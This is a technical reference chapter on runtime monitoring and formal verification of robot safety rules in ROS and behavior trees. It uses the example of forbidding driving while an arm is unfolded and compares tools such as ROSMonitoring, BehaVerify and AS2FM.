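A true-or-false predicate doesn't show how close the arm is to the limit. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL with time intervals and predicates over real-valued signals, and it can assign each formula a number, called its robustness, that measures this margin. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) defines the margin of a predicate f > c as f − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two margins, and "always" takes the smallest margin over the period. In the paper's example, a controller's output should always stay at or below 1.1. One run satisfies this with a margin of +0.048, and another violates it with a margin of −0.198 because its output peaks 0.198 above the limit. For the folded arm, the margin is the smallest value of ε − |qᵢ − sᵢ| over all joints. If the tolerance is 0.05 rad and the joint farthest from its stored position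 is off by 0.04 rad, the margin is +0.01 rad. The predicate is still true, but an engineer who logs the margin can see whether the arm sags more each week.

A monitor can enforce a precondition by blocking messages because the precondition depends only on the present and the past. A property such as "every request gets an answer within five seconds" also depends on the future. RTAMT, the monitoring library that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe, rewrites such a property as one about the past and evaluates it five seconds later, when it is too late to block the request.

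### Tools that block and tools that report

A monitor can report violations by subscribing to a topic like any other node, but to block messages it has to sit between the sender and the receiver. ROS has no standard place for a monitor there, so the tools that block messages have first had to break the connection between the two nodes.

*ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) checks and blocks messages in the first generation of ROS, in which a central program called the Master gives each node the addresses of the others. RVMaster replaces the Master and gives nodes the address of a monitor instead of the real publisher's. A firewall hides the original Master, so nodes cannot bypass the monitor by querying the original Master directly.

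They tried ROSRV on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle that could shoot itself with its paintball gun. The rule that prevents this is an early example of a skill precondition outside the planner. One piece of code reads the joint positions and sets a variable to true only if the gun's tilt is above −0.45. A second piece intercepts each trigger message and drops it if the variable is false. The variable starts out false, so the gun cannot fire before the first joint reading arrives. If the readings stopped later, however, the variable would keep its last value, like a stale blackboard entry in a behavior tree. ROSRV could also change messages, for example to reduce an acceleration that would tip the vehicle over. With just over ten nodes, it delayed messages by a few milliseconds.

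Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) report in *ROSMonitoring* that the latest version of ROSRV ran only on a ROS release whose support had ended in 2014. This was one of their main reasons for building a new tool. ROSMonitoring renames topics and leaves the ROS Master unchanged. For example, if a node `talker` publishes on the topic `chatter`, the tool edits the launch file so that `talker` publishes on `chatter_mon` instead. A generated monitor then subscribes to `chatter_mon` and republishes on `chatter` the messages that pass the check, so the listener receives only those.

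A separate program, the oracle, checks the messages. The monitor translates each message into JSON, a structured text format, then sends it to the oracle and waits for a verdict. In "log" mode the monitor only records events, and in "filter" mode it withholds the messages that violate the property. Because the oracle is separate, an engineer can switch from one specification language to another without changing the rest of the robot.

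Ferrando and colleagues tested the filter on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. Their property limits the speed in a movement command to 10 for turns and 15 for straight driving. They chose these limits by experiment to keep the rover from rolling over. Because a human sends the commands, there was no sending node to edit, so the tool renamed the topic on the receiving side. A monitor in front of the receiver checks messages from every sender on that topic, including any the engineer has forgotten.

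The first version of ROSMonitoring could monitor only topics. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) added services, for which the monitor checks both the request and the reply, and took into account the order in which messages on different topics were published. This order matters for preconditions. If a message that the arm is no longer folded is published before a drive request but reaches the oracle after it, the oracle judges the request by the arm's old position. Waiting for the earlier message helps, but it can cause a deadlock if that message never comes.

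Several other tools connect ROS to monitors that only report. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) combines three existing programs. The engineer writes a requirement in restricted English in FRET, a requirements editor from NASA's Ames Research Center. In the paper's example, if a drone's motor draws too much current for ten seconds in high wind, the current has to drop within another ten. FRET turns the sentence into temporal logic, Ogma translates the logic into the monitoring language Copilot, and Copilot produces C code that always finishes in predictable time. When the drone violates the requirement, a generated ROS 2 node publishes an empty message on a topic reserved for that requirement. The node publishes nothing when there is no violation, so the topic looks the same if the monitor has crashed.

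TeSSLa and RTLola are languages in which an engineer defines new streams of values from the streams that the robot publishes. *TeSSLa-ROS-Bridge* (Begemann, Kallwies and colleagues, 2023) connects TeSSLa to ROS. *A ROS Adapter for RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues) does the same for RTLola, and its adapter can also answer service calls. On a drone looking for people near its landing site, the vision software sent every detection to the monitor, which replied whether the laser scanner had found a matching object within the last 200 milliseconds. A program could call the monitor in the same way to check that an arm is folded before driving, but the precondition would be enforced only if the program made the call and acted on the reply.

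| Tool | How an engineer writes the rule | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|
| ROSRV | events with C++ code, or temporal formulas over events | the monitor drops or changes the message |
| ROSMonitoring | any language with a suitable oracle | in filter mode, the monitor withholds the message |
| FRET, Ogma and Copilot | restricted English | a node publishes an empty message |
| RTAMT | signal temporal logic | the library returns a negative margin |
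| TeSSLa-ROS-Bridge | stream definitions | an output stream carries the result |
| RTLola adapter | stream definitions | a node publishes the verdict or returns it to the caller |

A tool that only reports violations can still help with enforcement if another program reads its reports and cancels the drive or switches to a safe controller. For a precondition this is second best, because by then Nav2 has received the goal and the robot may already be moving.

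### Monitoring a ROS 2 action

On a ROS 2 robot, `navigate(kitchen)` normally travels as an action goal, which none of these tools treats as a single unit. Paltrinieri and Ferrando closed this gap in 2026 with an extension of ROSMonitoring. For an action called `navigate_to_pose`, the three services and two topics that make up the action are these endpoints:

| Endpoint | Type | What it carries |
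|---|---|---|
| `/navigate_to_pose/_action/send_goal` | service | the goal, and the server's decision to accept or reject it |
| `/navigate_to_pose/_action/get_result` | service | the request for the final result, and the result |
| `/navigate_to_pose/_action/cancel_goal` | service | a request to cancel one or more goals, and the reply |
| `/navigate_to_pose/_action/feedback` | topic | progress of a particular goal |
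| `/navigate_to_pose/_action/status` | topic | the state of active and recently finished goals |

ROSMonitoring 2.0 could already intercept each of the five kinds of message in a ROS action separately, but the oracle could not link a feedback message to the goal it had approved earlier. In the extension, an engineer declares the action once and the tool generates all five interceptions. The monitor labels every event with its step in the action, such as `start_action_request` or `feedback`, and with the goal's identifier. A service reply does not always contain the identifier, so the monitor takes it from the matching request.

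The monitor also keeps a list of running goals. It adds a goal only after the server has accepted it and the oracle has approved the server's reply, and removes it once the result arrives or a cancellation succeeds. Messages are instantaneous, so the list is what allows a property to refer to an ongoing action, such as a drive.

Blocking an action takes more care than blocking a topic. If the monitor simply swallowed a goal request, the client would wait forever for a reply. If it swallowed a feedback message, the client would miss an update while the robot carried on driving, because the server already has the goal and does not depend on anyone reading its feedback. Even withholding the server's acceptance would not help, since the goal would still be running. The only way to stop it is to send a cancellation with the goal's identifier. The extension therefore reacts differently at each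 step:

| Where the violation occurs | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| goal request | keeps it from the server and tells the client that the goal was rejected |
| server's acceptance of the goal | cancels the goal and tells the client that it was rejected |
| feedback or status | tries to cancel the goal or goals concerned and withholds the message |
| request for the result | keeps it from the server and returns the status "unknown"; the goal goes on running |
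| result | returns the status "aborted" to the client |
| cancellation request | keeps it from the server and tells the client that the cancellation was rejected |
| reply to a cancellation | repeats the cancellation at the server and tells the client that it was rejected |

Preconditions belong on the goal request rather than the acceptance (the first two rows), because a rule on the request prevents the drive, while a rule on the acceptance stops a drive that Nav2 may already have begun. The monitor can also act as a guard by using the feedback in the third row, which arrives throughout the drive and lets the oracle check the arm each time.

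As the row on cancellation requests shows, an engineer can forbid cancellations, but a carelessly written property can also do so by accident. Suppose the oracle uses the two-state machine for the folded-arm rule and the machine has reached "violated". If the oracle returned that verdict for every later event, the monitor would also refuse an operator's request to cancel a drive. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's oracle avoids this by rechecking the formula inside the relevant "always" for each goal request.

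### The Husky and its arm

In their case study on the simulated Husky with its Kinova arm, Nav2 drives the base, MoveIt 2 plans the arm's movements, and a third package, ros2_control, runs the controllers that carry them out. Just as Nav2 does not check the arm, MoveIt 2 does not check whether the robot is driving. The monitor reads the messages of both and enforces three properties:

```
P1: G (nav_request → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry))
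P2: G (arm_request → ¬navigation_active)
P3: G (gripper_open_request → ¬navigation_active)
```

P1 is the folded-arm rule with two permitted poses, STOWED and CARRY. During a drive, P2 rejects new arm movements and P3 rejects requests to open the gripper. The oracle computes `arm_stowed` and `arm_carry` from the joint positions. `navigation_active` is true from when Nav2 accepts a goal until Nav2 reports that the goal has ended, so it depends on the new support for actions.

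Paltrinieri and Ferrando ran two scenarios, each with and without the monitor. In the first, the robot folds its arm and starts a five-metre drive. During the drive, a program sends MoveIt 2 a request to move the arm to the READY pose. Without the monitor, the arm unfolds while the robot drives. When the monitor is running, it rejects the movement before the arm's controller receives it, and the robot finishes the drive with its arm folded. After the drive, the monitor allows a new request for the same movement.

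In the second scenario, the robot picks up a box, moves the arm to CARRY and starts another five-metre drive. After two metres, a program sends a command to open the gripper. The box falls unless the monitor is running to keep the gripper shut.

These runs are good evidence for P2 and P3, though only in simulation and with one violation of each. They are much weaker evidence for P1, because neither scenario asks the robot to drive with its arm out. The monitor correctly approved every drive, but it would have done the same if a bug, such as reading the wrong joint, had made `arm_stowed` always true. The mechanism for rejecting a goal clearly works, since P2 and P3 use it too. However, the runs don't test whether the comparison of joint positions returns false when it should. One more run, requesting a drive with the arm in READY, would test this.

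### A case that P1, P2 and P3 allow

The following case is this reference's own analysis of the formulas, and Paltrinieri and Ferrando did not test it. All three properties check something at the moment of a request. Suppose the robot is standing still with its arm in STOWED, and two requests arrive shortly after each other, first one for the arm and then one for the base:

| Time | Event | Check | Outcome |
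|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | request to move the arm to READY | P2: `navigation_active` is false | the monitor forwards the goal and the controller accepts it |
| 0.10 s | request to drive to the kitchen | P1: the joints are still within tolerance, so `arm_stowed` is true | the monitor forwards the goal and Nav2 accepts it |
| 0.40 s | the arm leaves STOWED | none, because there is no new request | the robot drives with its arm unfolding |

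None of the three formulas is ever false. The monitor does everything its properties require, but the robot still does what those properties were meant to prevent.

The length of the dangerous interval depends on the tolerance ε. If a joint starts from rest and accelerates at a constant rate α, it turns by αt²/2 in t seconds, so it leaves the tolerance at t = √(2ε/α). With ε = 0.05 rad and α = 1 rad/s², that is about 0.32 seconds. Any delay before the arm starts moving, or before its new position reaches the oracle, lengthens the interval. Two people at two consoles would rarely issue commands that close together, but a planner that dispatches two skills at once could do so regularly.

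A fourth property, which mirrors P2, closes the gap:

```
P4: G (nav_request → ¬arm_active)
```

Here `arm_active` is true from when the monitor forwards an arm goal until the controller rejects the goal or reports that it has ended. In the example it is true at 0.10 s, so the monitor rejects the drive. Once the arm has reached READY, `arm_active` is false again, but the monitor then rejects the drive because of P1.

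`arm_active` becomes true when the monitor forwards the goal. If it became true only when the controller accepted the goal, the monitor could let a drive request through before then. P2 has this weakness in the other direction, because `navigation_active` becomes true only when Nav2 accepts a goal. If an arm request arrives after the monitor has forwarded a drive request but before Nav2 has accepted it, `navigation_active` is still false and P2 doesn't block the arm. Setting both predicates at the forwarding step removes the problem, provided that the monitor checks a request and updates the predicate in one uninterrupted step. The gripper also needs a version of P4, because a request to open it just before a drive satisfies P3.

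Under P4, if the arm's controller crashes without reporting that its goal has ended, `arm_active` stays true and the robot cannot drive until someone resets it. This is usually the right way for a safety rule to fail.

Even with P4, the arm can come out during a drive without any request, because someone pulls it or a joint slips. Only a guard catches that, for example

`G (nav_feedback → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry))`

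which the monitor would check at every feedback message and enforce by cancelling the drive. The extension supports this, but Paltrinieri and Ferrando list cancellation among the things they still have to evaluate. They also describe a hazard that no rule about running arm goals covers: a robot may have finished grasping a fixed handle and still be holding on to it when the drive begins. For such cases they suggest combining the monitor with a state machine that tracks the robot's condition.

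### What monitoring costs

The monitor sends each intercepted message to the oracle and waits for a verdict before continuing. To measure the overhead, Paltrinieri and Ferrando used a ROS action in which a client requests the first s Fibonacci numbers and the server returns them, publishing the growing sequence as feedback. They varied the number of client-server pairs from 1 to 20, the number of goals per pair from 1 to 20, and s from 2 to 20. They ran each of the 7,600 combinations five times with the monitor and five times without it. The oracle approved every message without evaluating a property, so the measured overhead doesn't include property evaluation.

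The median slowdown factor was 6.52. In the largest condition, 400 goals took 0.877 seconds without the monitor and 8.766 seconds with it, ten times as long. For a single client-server pair, the added time grew almost in proportion to the number of goals, at about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action for the plotted sequence lengths. Across all conditions, the median added time per action rose with sequence length, from 5.45 milliseconds at s = 2 to 16.80 at s = 20.

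The slowdown of 6.52 was measured on very short Fibonacci computations, and a longer action such as driving would be slowed far less. If an action takes time T without the monitor and the monitor adds c, the slowdown is (T + c)/T = 1 + c/T. In the largest condition, T was about 2.2 milliseconds per goal and c was about 20 milliseconds, which gives a slowdown of about ten. Adding the same 20 milliseconds to a one-minute drive gives a slowdown of 1.0003.

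The added time would not be exactly the same for a drive, because it depends on the number and size of the messages. In the benchmark, going from s = 2 to s = 20 adds 18 feedback messages and 11.35 milliseconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds per message, including the extra time for the longer sequences. If Nav2 published feedback ten times a second, a one-minute drive would produce 600 messages and keep the monitor busy for roughly 0.4 seconds. This would not delay the wheels, because the server does not wait for its feedback to arrive.

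Fast sensor topics are more of a concern. The oracle needs the joint positions to compute `arm_stowed`, and a robot may publish them hundreds of times a second. At 0.6 milliseconds per message, one connection to the oracle could handle at most around 1,600 messages a second. Ferrando and colleagues' measurements from 2020, with an older version on a different computer, fit this estimate. A single monitor handled 1,000 messages a second without a noticeable effect, but at 5,000 the system ran almost four times slower and messages arrived up to several seconds late. Using ten monitors, one for each topic, reduced the overhead at 5,000 messages a second from about 270 percent to about 9 percent.

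In the extension for actions, all endpoints of one monitor share a single connection. The benchmark sent its goals one after another, so nobody has measured how long a drive request waits when several actions are running at once. A late request only delays the robot's start, but a late joint position is worse because the oracle then approves drives based on where the arm used to be. In a guard, the delay adds directly to t_sense in the stopping distance, so at 1 m/s a two-second backlog lets the robot travel two more metres with its arm out.

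## Formal checks on behavior trees, before and during a run

A runtime monitor finds a violation only when it happens. A behavior tree exists as a file before the robot moves, so a program can search it in advance for a run in which `navigate` starts with the arm out. For this search, someone has to add a model of the skills and their surroundings, because the file contains the control nodes and the names of the leaves, but not what `FoldArm` does to the arm or whether it can fail. A proof about the tree holds only relative to that model.

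### Conditional behavior trees

*Conditional Behavior Trees* (Giunchiglia, Colledanchise and colleagues, 2019) attaches preconditions (what an action needs) and postconditions (what it changes) to every action in a tree, much as a PDDL file does. In this simple model, an action that succeeds makes its postconditions true and leaves all other facts as they were, while an action that fails changes nothing.

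The tree's structure determines which outcomes can follow each other. A sequence of three actions allows four courses of events: the first action fails, the second fails, the third fails, or all three succeed. A conditional behavior tree is executable if, for every course of events it allows, there is some history of the facts in which each action's preconditions hold when the tree ticks it.

Take a robot that has to bring a cup from a table to the kitchen:

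| Skill | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| `pick(cup)` | `at_table` | `holding_cup`, not `arm_folded` |
| `fold_arm` | none | `arm_folded` |
| `navigate(kitchen)` | `arm_folded` | `in_kitchen`, not `at_table` |

An engineer might put these under a sequence in either of two orders. If the robot starts at the table with its arm folded and every action succeeds, the runs look like this:

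| Step | Order A | `arm_folded` before the action | Order B | `arm_folded` before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `pick(cup)` | true | `fold_arm` | true |
| 1 | `fold_arm` | false | `pick(cup)` | true |
| 2 | `navigate(kitchen)` | true | `navigate(kitchen)` | false |

Order A is executable, but Order B is not, because two of its four courses of events reach `navigate`, both with the arm unfolded. No other starting position would help, since `pick` always unfolds the arm.

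To find such cases automatically, Giunchiglia and colleagues turn the question into a formula of propositional logic, with a variable for each action and each fact at each step. One part describes the runs that the tree allows, and the other requires at least one action to execute while one of its preconditions is false. A standard solver then looks for values that make both parts true. For order B, it would find values with `navigate` true and `arm_folded` false at step 2, which describe the faulty run. If no such values exist, the tree is executable. Building and solving the formula took under 100 milliseconds on the small trees that Giunchiglia and colleagues tested.

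A tree that is not executable can still return success. In one of the paper's examples, a robot drives to the kitchen to find and fetch a bottle, and a fallback makes it ask a person for help if anything goes wrong. Asking for help requires a person nearby, but the robot has just driven away from the person. As long as it finds and fetches the bottle, the fallback never ticks the request for help and the tree returns success, so repeated successful demonstrations would not reveal the fault. Order B can also return success, because the drive succeeds if the robot happens to hit nothing on the way. Conversely, an executable tree may well return failure, for example because the path is blocked.

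The model leaves out much of what can go wrong during a drive. Every action in it takes exactly one step and never returns running, so the check treats a reactive sequence and a sequence with memory as the same. Only the robot's own actions can change anything, so the model excludes cases such as a person pulling the arm out. Giunchiglia and colleagues therefore still want software to check the conditions of each action during the run.

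### Looking for missing data in Magazino's trees

Magazino, a company in Munich, builds mobile robots that pick items from warehouse shelves. In its behavior trees, leaves pass data to each other. For example, one leaf computes a pose and another, far away in the tree, uses it. If an unusual series of failures makes the tree skip the first leaf, the second runs without its input and the robot has to stop. Such bugs can go unnoticed for weeks because they are often in branches that handle rare problems.

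*Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees* (Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues, 2023) uses a classical planner to search for faults in which a leaf runs without its input. The planner's goal is that faulty state, and its actions are the moves that the tree's nodes can make, such as a leaf failing or a sequence advancing to its next child. Any plan it finds shows how to reproduce the fault. If no plan exists, the leaf never runs without its input.

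Each search concerns one input of one leaf, so most of the tree is irrelevant. The program replaces any subtree that neither produces nor uses that input with a single leaf that can succeed or fail. The whole check nearly always took well under a second in tests on random trees, the largest of which had over 3,000 nodes.

The method found only minor cases of missing input in Magazino's production trees. Köckemann and colleagues had expected this, because several hundred robots were already using these trees every day. The result shows that the method works on real trees, but a count of the bugs it finds in new trees before they reach a warehouse would be more informative.

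The same method can check ordinary preconditions. `fold_arm` would produce data called `arm_folded`, which `navigate` would require. To catch order B, the model must also represent `pick` as making that data unavailable again. Köckemann and colleagues describe how to add this, but they leave full support for conditional behavior trees to future work.

### Exploring every state of a tree

Model checking can cover drives that last many ticks and conditions that change along the way. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) translates each node of a tree into a small automaton in the formal language Fiacre. The Tina toolset then explores all the states that these automata can reach together. The Hippo engine can run the same model on the robot, with real sensors and skills connected to its leaves. The robot therefore runs the control logic that Tina checked,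 and engineers don't have to recode it by hand.

For the check, Ingrand's model normally lets a condition return success or failure on any tick, regardless of what happened before, and lets an action return any of its three values. A property proved this way holds whatever the sensors report. But some counterexamples may be impossible in practice, such as a battery that is empty on one tick and full on the next.

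Ingrand tried this on a drone that surveys an area. Its tree has 38 nodes, and Tina took an hour and a quarter to explore about 49 million states. One of Nav2's navigation trees had 172 million states and took just over an hour and a half. Tina proved, among other things, that the drone's tree never raises the flight level above the limit and that, if every node takes one unit of time, a critical battery always leads to an attempt to land within two units.

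A year later, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, rebuilt the drone's tree for their own tool and found a run in which the battery is critical and the drone doesn't land. The cause is a sequence with memory that measures the battery and then, if the charge is low, sends the drone to the charging station. While the drone is on its way, the sequence resumes at the flight and skips the measurement, so if the battery becomes critical, the drone keeps flying to the station. The published tree had already been through a model checker, but it still contained the mistake of putting a guard in a sequence with memory.

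Serbinowska and colleagues attribute the difference to the properties Ingrand chose to check, but Ingrand did check what happens when the battery is critical. The difference more likely comes from how the battery is modeled. In Ingrand's tree, the variable `battery` changes only when the leaf that measures it runs. Nothing measures the battery during the flight to the charging station, so in the model it cannot become critical then. In the counterexample from BehaVerify, the battery becomes critical while the tree is skipping the measurement, as a real battery could. The two proofs do not contradict each other, because they model the battery differently.

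### BehaVerify

An engineer using BehaVerify writes a single text file containing the tree, its variables, the rules for how the environment changes, and the properties to check. The tree's leaves can change its blackboard variables during a tick, while environment variables change only between ticks. If a rule allows several new values for an environment variable, the checker explores all of them. BehaVerify translates the file into a model for nuXmv, an existing model checker, which either confirms each property or returns a counterexample. BehaVerify can then draw the counterexample as a series of pictures of the tree, one per tick.

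The properties can be invariants, LTL formulas or formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which can also express that something remains possible. In one of the paper's examples, a drone picks a random direction on every tick. It might fly north and south forever, so it is not guaranteed to eventually reach its goal. However, it can still reach the goal from wherever it is, a property that requires CTL to express.

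For the folded-arm rule, an engineer could declare `arm_folded` as an environment variable that may be true or false after each tick. The invariant would be that `Navigate` is never active while `arm_folded` is false. This invariant holds for a reactive sequence. If the sequence resumed at `Navigate` instead, nuXmv would return a two-tick counterexample, with the arm folded on the first tick and out on the second. The check covers someone pulling the arm out at any tick of the drive, a case that conditional behavior trees do not cover.

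However, the invariant is defined over ticks, and BehaVerify assumes that the surroundings don't change during a tick, so in its model the arm can't extend between the condition and the action. The invariant also ignores stopping distance, so a robot that satisfies it can still travel some way with its arm out.

A simple translation would give the model checker one transition for each node that the tick visits. BehaVerify instead computes the result of a whole tick and makes it a single transition. Serbinowska and colleagues compared the two on trees of increasing size, with a limit of five minutes:

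| Nodes | CTL, one transition per tick | CTL, one per node | LTL, one transition per tick | LTL, one per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | over 5 min | 153.65 s | over 5 min |

In an earlier comparison, Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees*, checked trees of up to 20,000 nodes, while a rival tool, MoVe4BT, reached 200. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the main difficulty is the number of states, not nodes. With one transition per tick, the number of states depends on the variables and how many values each can take. A short tree with six finely measured joint angles could be harder to check than a long one with a few true-or-false facts. It therefore makes sense to give the checker `arm_folded` instead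 of the joint angles that determine it.

The variables also need a limited range of values. Serbinowska and colleagues prove that a tree whose blackboard can store arbitrarily large integers is as powerful as a Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide every property of every such tree. If every variable has finitely many possible values, the tree is equivalent to a finite-state machine, and a model checker can examine all its states.

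A leaf can even be a neural network if its inputs have few enough values to list. BehaVerify runs the network on every possible input and stores the outputs in a table. In one test, each of two networks steered a drone around obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid, which gave 10,000 combinations of position and goal. One network had matched its training data perfectly and the other in 99.95 percent of cases. nuXmv proved that the drone would never hit an obstacle with either network, but with the less accurate one it could stop short of its goal and stay there forever.

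BehaVerify follows a Python library called PyTrees, so engineers have to be careful when they copy a tree into it from BehaviorTree.CPP. According to Serbinowska and colleagues, a PyTrees sequence corresponds to a `ReactiveSequence` in BehaviorTree.CPP. If an engineer copies a plain `Sequence` under the same name, BehaVerify may prove that the guard works in a tree that differs from the one the robot runs.

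### Adding the skills and the world to the model

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by reading BehaviorTree.CPP's XML files directly. It also models more of the robot. The engineer describes the leaves, the ROS 2 nodes behind them and the environment as state machines that exchange messages, and the environment's model can include probabilities.

One test of the tool used a model of an assembly robot that moves a block and should start a recovery routine if the block falls from its gripper. In the model, the block falls half the time. The tool reported a probability of only 0.499 that the robot either finishes the move or starts the recovery in time, because the tree checked for a fallen block only before the move began. Replacing `Sequence` with `ReactiveSequence` raised the probability to 1.

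The figure is an estimate, because this method, statistical model checking, simulates random runs instead of exploring every state. Henkel and colleagues asked for an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, which requires about 18,400 runs under the standard Chernoff bound. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 18,400 runs is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^18,400, or about 17 percent. The tool would therefore usually report a probability of 1 for a tree that occasionally fails. This makes the method a poor way to check a rule about a rare and serious accident, but a quick way to find a guard that doesn't work. Checking the assembly robot took less than a second.

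Simulation also scales better to large models. On a grid world with a single robot, BehaVerify was faster than Henkel and colleagues' method for grids up to about 110 cells wide. On wider grids, BehaVerify's running time grew exponentially, while the other method's grew linearly.

### Monitors that know the tree

A check before the run covers only events included in the model. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a model of the robot to build monitors for the run itself. It models the tree, the skills its leaves call, and the components behind those skills, such as the navigation software, as state machines that communicate through channels holding one message at a time. Properties refer to the messages on these channels, so a monitor can compare what a component reported with how the tree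 responded.

The robot has to drive to a destination, but go to its charging station whenever the battery falls below 30 percent. One property is that the battery reading never falls below 20 percent. Another is that if the reading is 30 percent or less during the drive, a command to go to the charging station follows within a fixed number of ticks.

In a simulation, Colledanchise and colleagues set the battery to 10 percent by hand, and the monitor for the 20 percent limit reported a violation. They then tried the same monitor on R1, a humanoid robot on wheels. The tree correctly sent R1 to the charging station when the battery ran low, but a person with a joypad kept driving it away until the charge fell below 20 percent. The monitor reported this violation too. No analysis of the tree would have predicted it, because the joypad's commands did not go through the tree.

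According to the group's companion paper, *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021), these monitors only warn the user, who then has to act. Each experiment contains only one deliberate violation, so the results show that the monitors can work but not how often they raise false alarms.

*Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Potteiger and colleagues, 2024) lets the tree itself respond to a monitor's verdicts. The engineer writes an LTL formula, chooses where in the tree to place the monitor, and specifies what the tree should do for each verdict. An existing program turns the formula into an automaton. After a violation, the tree can reset the monitor.

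Their example is a drone that normally flies two squares at a time across a grid with obstacles. One monitor checks whether the next move would end on an obstacle, and another checks whether it would reverse the previous move, which could trap the drone in a loop. If either reports a violation, the drone moves only one square. Because the monitors check each move before the drone makes it, a violation slows the drone instead of causing a crash. A tree could handle the folded-arm rule the same way, by folding the arm when a monitor reports that a planned drive would violate the rule.

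The monitors took about as long to run as those generated by NASA's Copilot, based on the median time over 10,000 simulated flights of 1,000 moves each. Copilot's version of the monitor against reversals reported each violation one step late, a documented feature of the tool, which is too late for a monitor that has to stop a move. Serbinowska and colleagues also considered a third tool, NuRV, but its smallest monitor file was 26 MB, compared with 582 KB for their own largest, and they didn't time it.

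A model checker can examine the tree and monitors together. With the monitors in place, nuXmv proved that the drone never hits an obstacle. Without the obstacle monitor, it found a run that ends in a crash. Proving that the drone always reaches its goal was much harder. The proof took about 25 minutes on a 9-by-9 grid, the easiest one available, and Serbinowska and colleagues did not complete it for any other grid.

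### When the condition itself is wrong

In another simulation, Colledanchise and colleagues left the tree unchanged but introduced a bug into the skill behind the condition `Battery Level Above 30%`, so that it returned success whenever the charge was above 20 percent. At 25 percent, the condition returned success and the robot kept driving. Any proof about the tree would still have been correct, since the tree sends the robot to the charging station whenever the condition returns failure.

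The monitor detected the problem because it read the charge directly from the battery component's messages instead of relying on the condition, and no command to go to the charging station followed. If the battery component had reported the wrong charge, the monitor would have missed the problem too.

The folded-arm rule has the same weakness. If `ArmFolded` reads the wrong joint or its tolerance is too loose, a model checker can correctly prove that `Navigate` never runs while `arm_folded` is false, and the robot can still drive with its elbow sticking out.

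## Executives with sole authority to start a skill

The joypad could keep the humanoid robot R1 from reaching its charging station because the joypad's commands didn't go through the behavior tree. If a robot has an executive program, a skill starts only when the executive accepts the request, whether the request comes from the behavior tree, the operator's console or the language-model planner.

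### From request to record

The executive needs a declaration of each skill that it can read. For a robot with an arm, two of them might look like this:

```
navigate(place)
  uses:           base
  precondition:   arm_folded
  guard:          arm_folded
  postcondition:  robot_at(place)
  may change:     robot_at, base_still

reach(object)
  uses:           arm
  precondition:   base_still
  guard:          base_still
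  postcondition:  gripper_at(object)
  may change:     gripper_at, arm_folded
```

The executive then repeats this loop:

1. Take the next request, which names a skill, its parameters and the program that wants it.
2. Look up the declaration. If there is none, or the parameters have the wrong type, reject the request.
3. Read the current value of each precondition and the list of active skills.
4. Reject the request if a precondition is false or its last sensor reading is too old. If the skill conflicts with an active one, reject it, make it wait, or cancel the active skill first.
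5. Otherwise accept the request, add the skill to the active list, and dispatch it.
6. Recheck the guard while the skill runs, and cancel the skill if the guard fails.
7. When the skill ends, check its postconditions, take it off the list, and record the request, the decision and the outcome.

Two skills conflict if they use the same part of the robot, or if one may change a predicate that the other's guard requires. For example, `reach` and `navigate` can't run at the same time because `reach` may change `arm_folded`, which `navigate` requires. These conflicts follow from the skills' declarations, so for a robot with 20 skills an engineer writes 20 declarations instead of a rule for each of the 190 pairs.

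This handles the case that the monitor's properties P1 to P3 did not catch, in which a request to drive arrived a tenth of a second after a request to unfold the arm. By then `reach` is on the active list, so the executive rejects `navigate` even though the joints are still in the folded position. The executive has to finish steps 3 to 5 for one request before it starts on the next, or both requests could pass before either skill is on the list.

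A single tree can't do the same if the two requests come from different programs. A mission tree that is driving the robot isn't informed when an operator's console requests the arm. Its `ArmFolded` guard fails only once the arm is out, and the robot then still travels its stopping distance before it halts.

If the executive cancels a drive so that the arm can move, it must wait until the base has stopped before starting the arm. Nav2 may accept the cancellation at once, but a robot driving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² takes half a second to stop. The executive's sole authority should cover only starting skills, because an emergency stop should not have to queue behind other requests.

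### The request checker at LAAS

The idea is older than ROS. At LAAS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, robots had a functional level of modules for sensing and motion, and a decisional level that planned and supervised the work. In *An Execution Control System for Autonomous Robots*, Ingrand and Py (2002) added a third level between them to protect the robot from faulty commands. Its program, later known as R2C, checked the requests that the decisional level sent to the modules and those that the modules sent each other.

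For each request, an engineer described the robot states in which it was acceptable and the resources it used. A compiler turned these descriptions into something close to an ordered binary decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one true-or-false variable and each path ends in an answer. No path in such a diagram tests a variable twice, so checking a rule over 30 predicates takes at most 30 tests, however complex the rule is. This limit suits checks that must finish in real time, but for some rules the diagram's size, and therefore the memory it needs, grows exponentially with the number of variables.

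In *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues explain that R2C controlled when a module's services ran and how they interacted, but did not supervise the module's start, execution and end phases once it had let a request through. They therefore replaced R2C with a controller generated from a model of the modules. In BIP, the framework they used, each component is an automaton, and connectors specify which transitions may happen together. For the folded-arm rule, a connector could tie the navigation module's step from "start" to "execute" to a state of the arm module, so the check would happen just before the wheels turn rather than when the request arrives. Engineers can also search the same model for deadlocks before the robot runs. The group tried the approach in simulation and on DALA, a wheeled robot.

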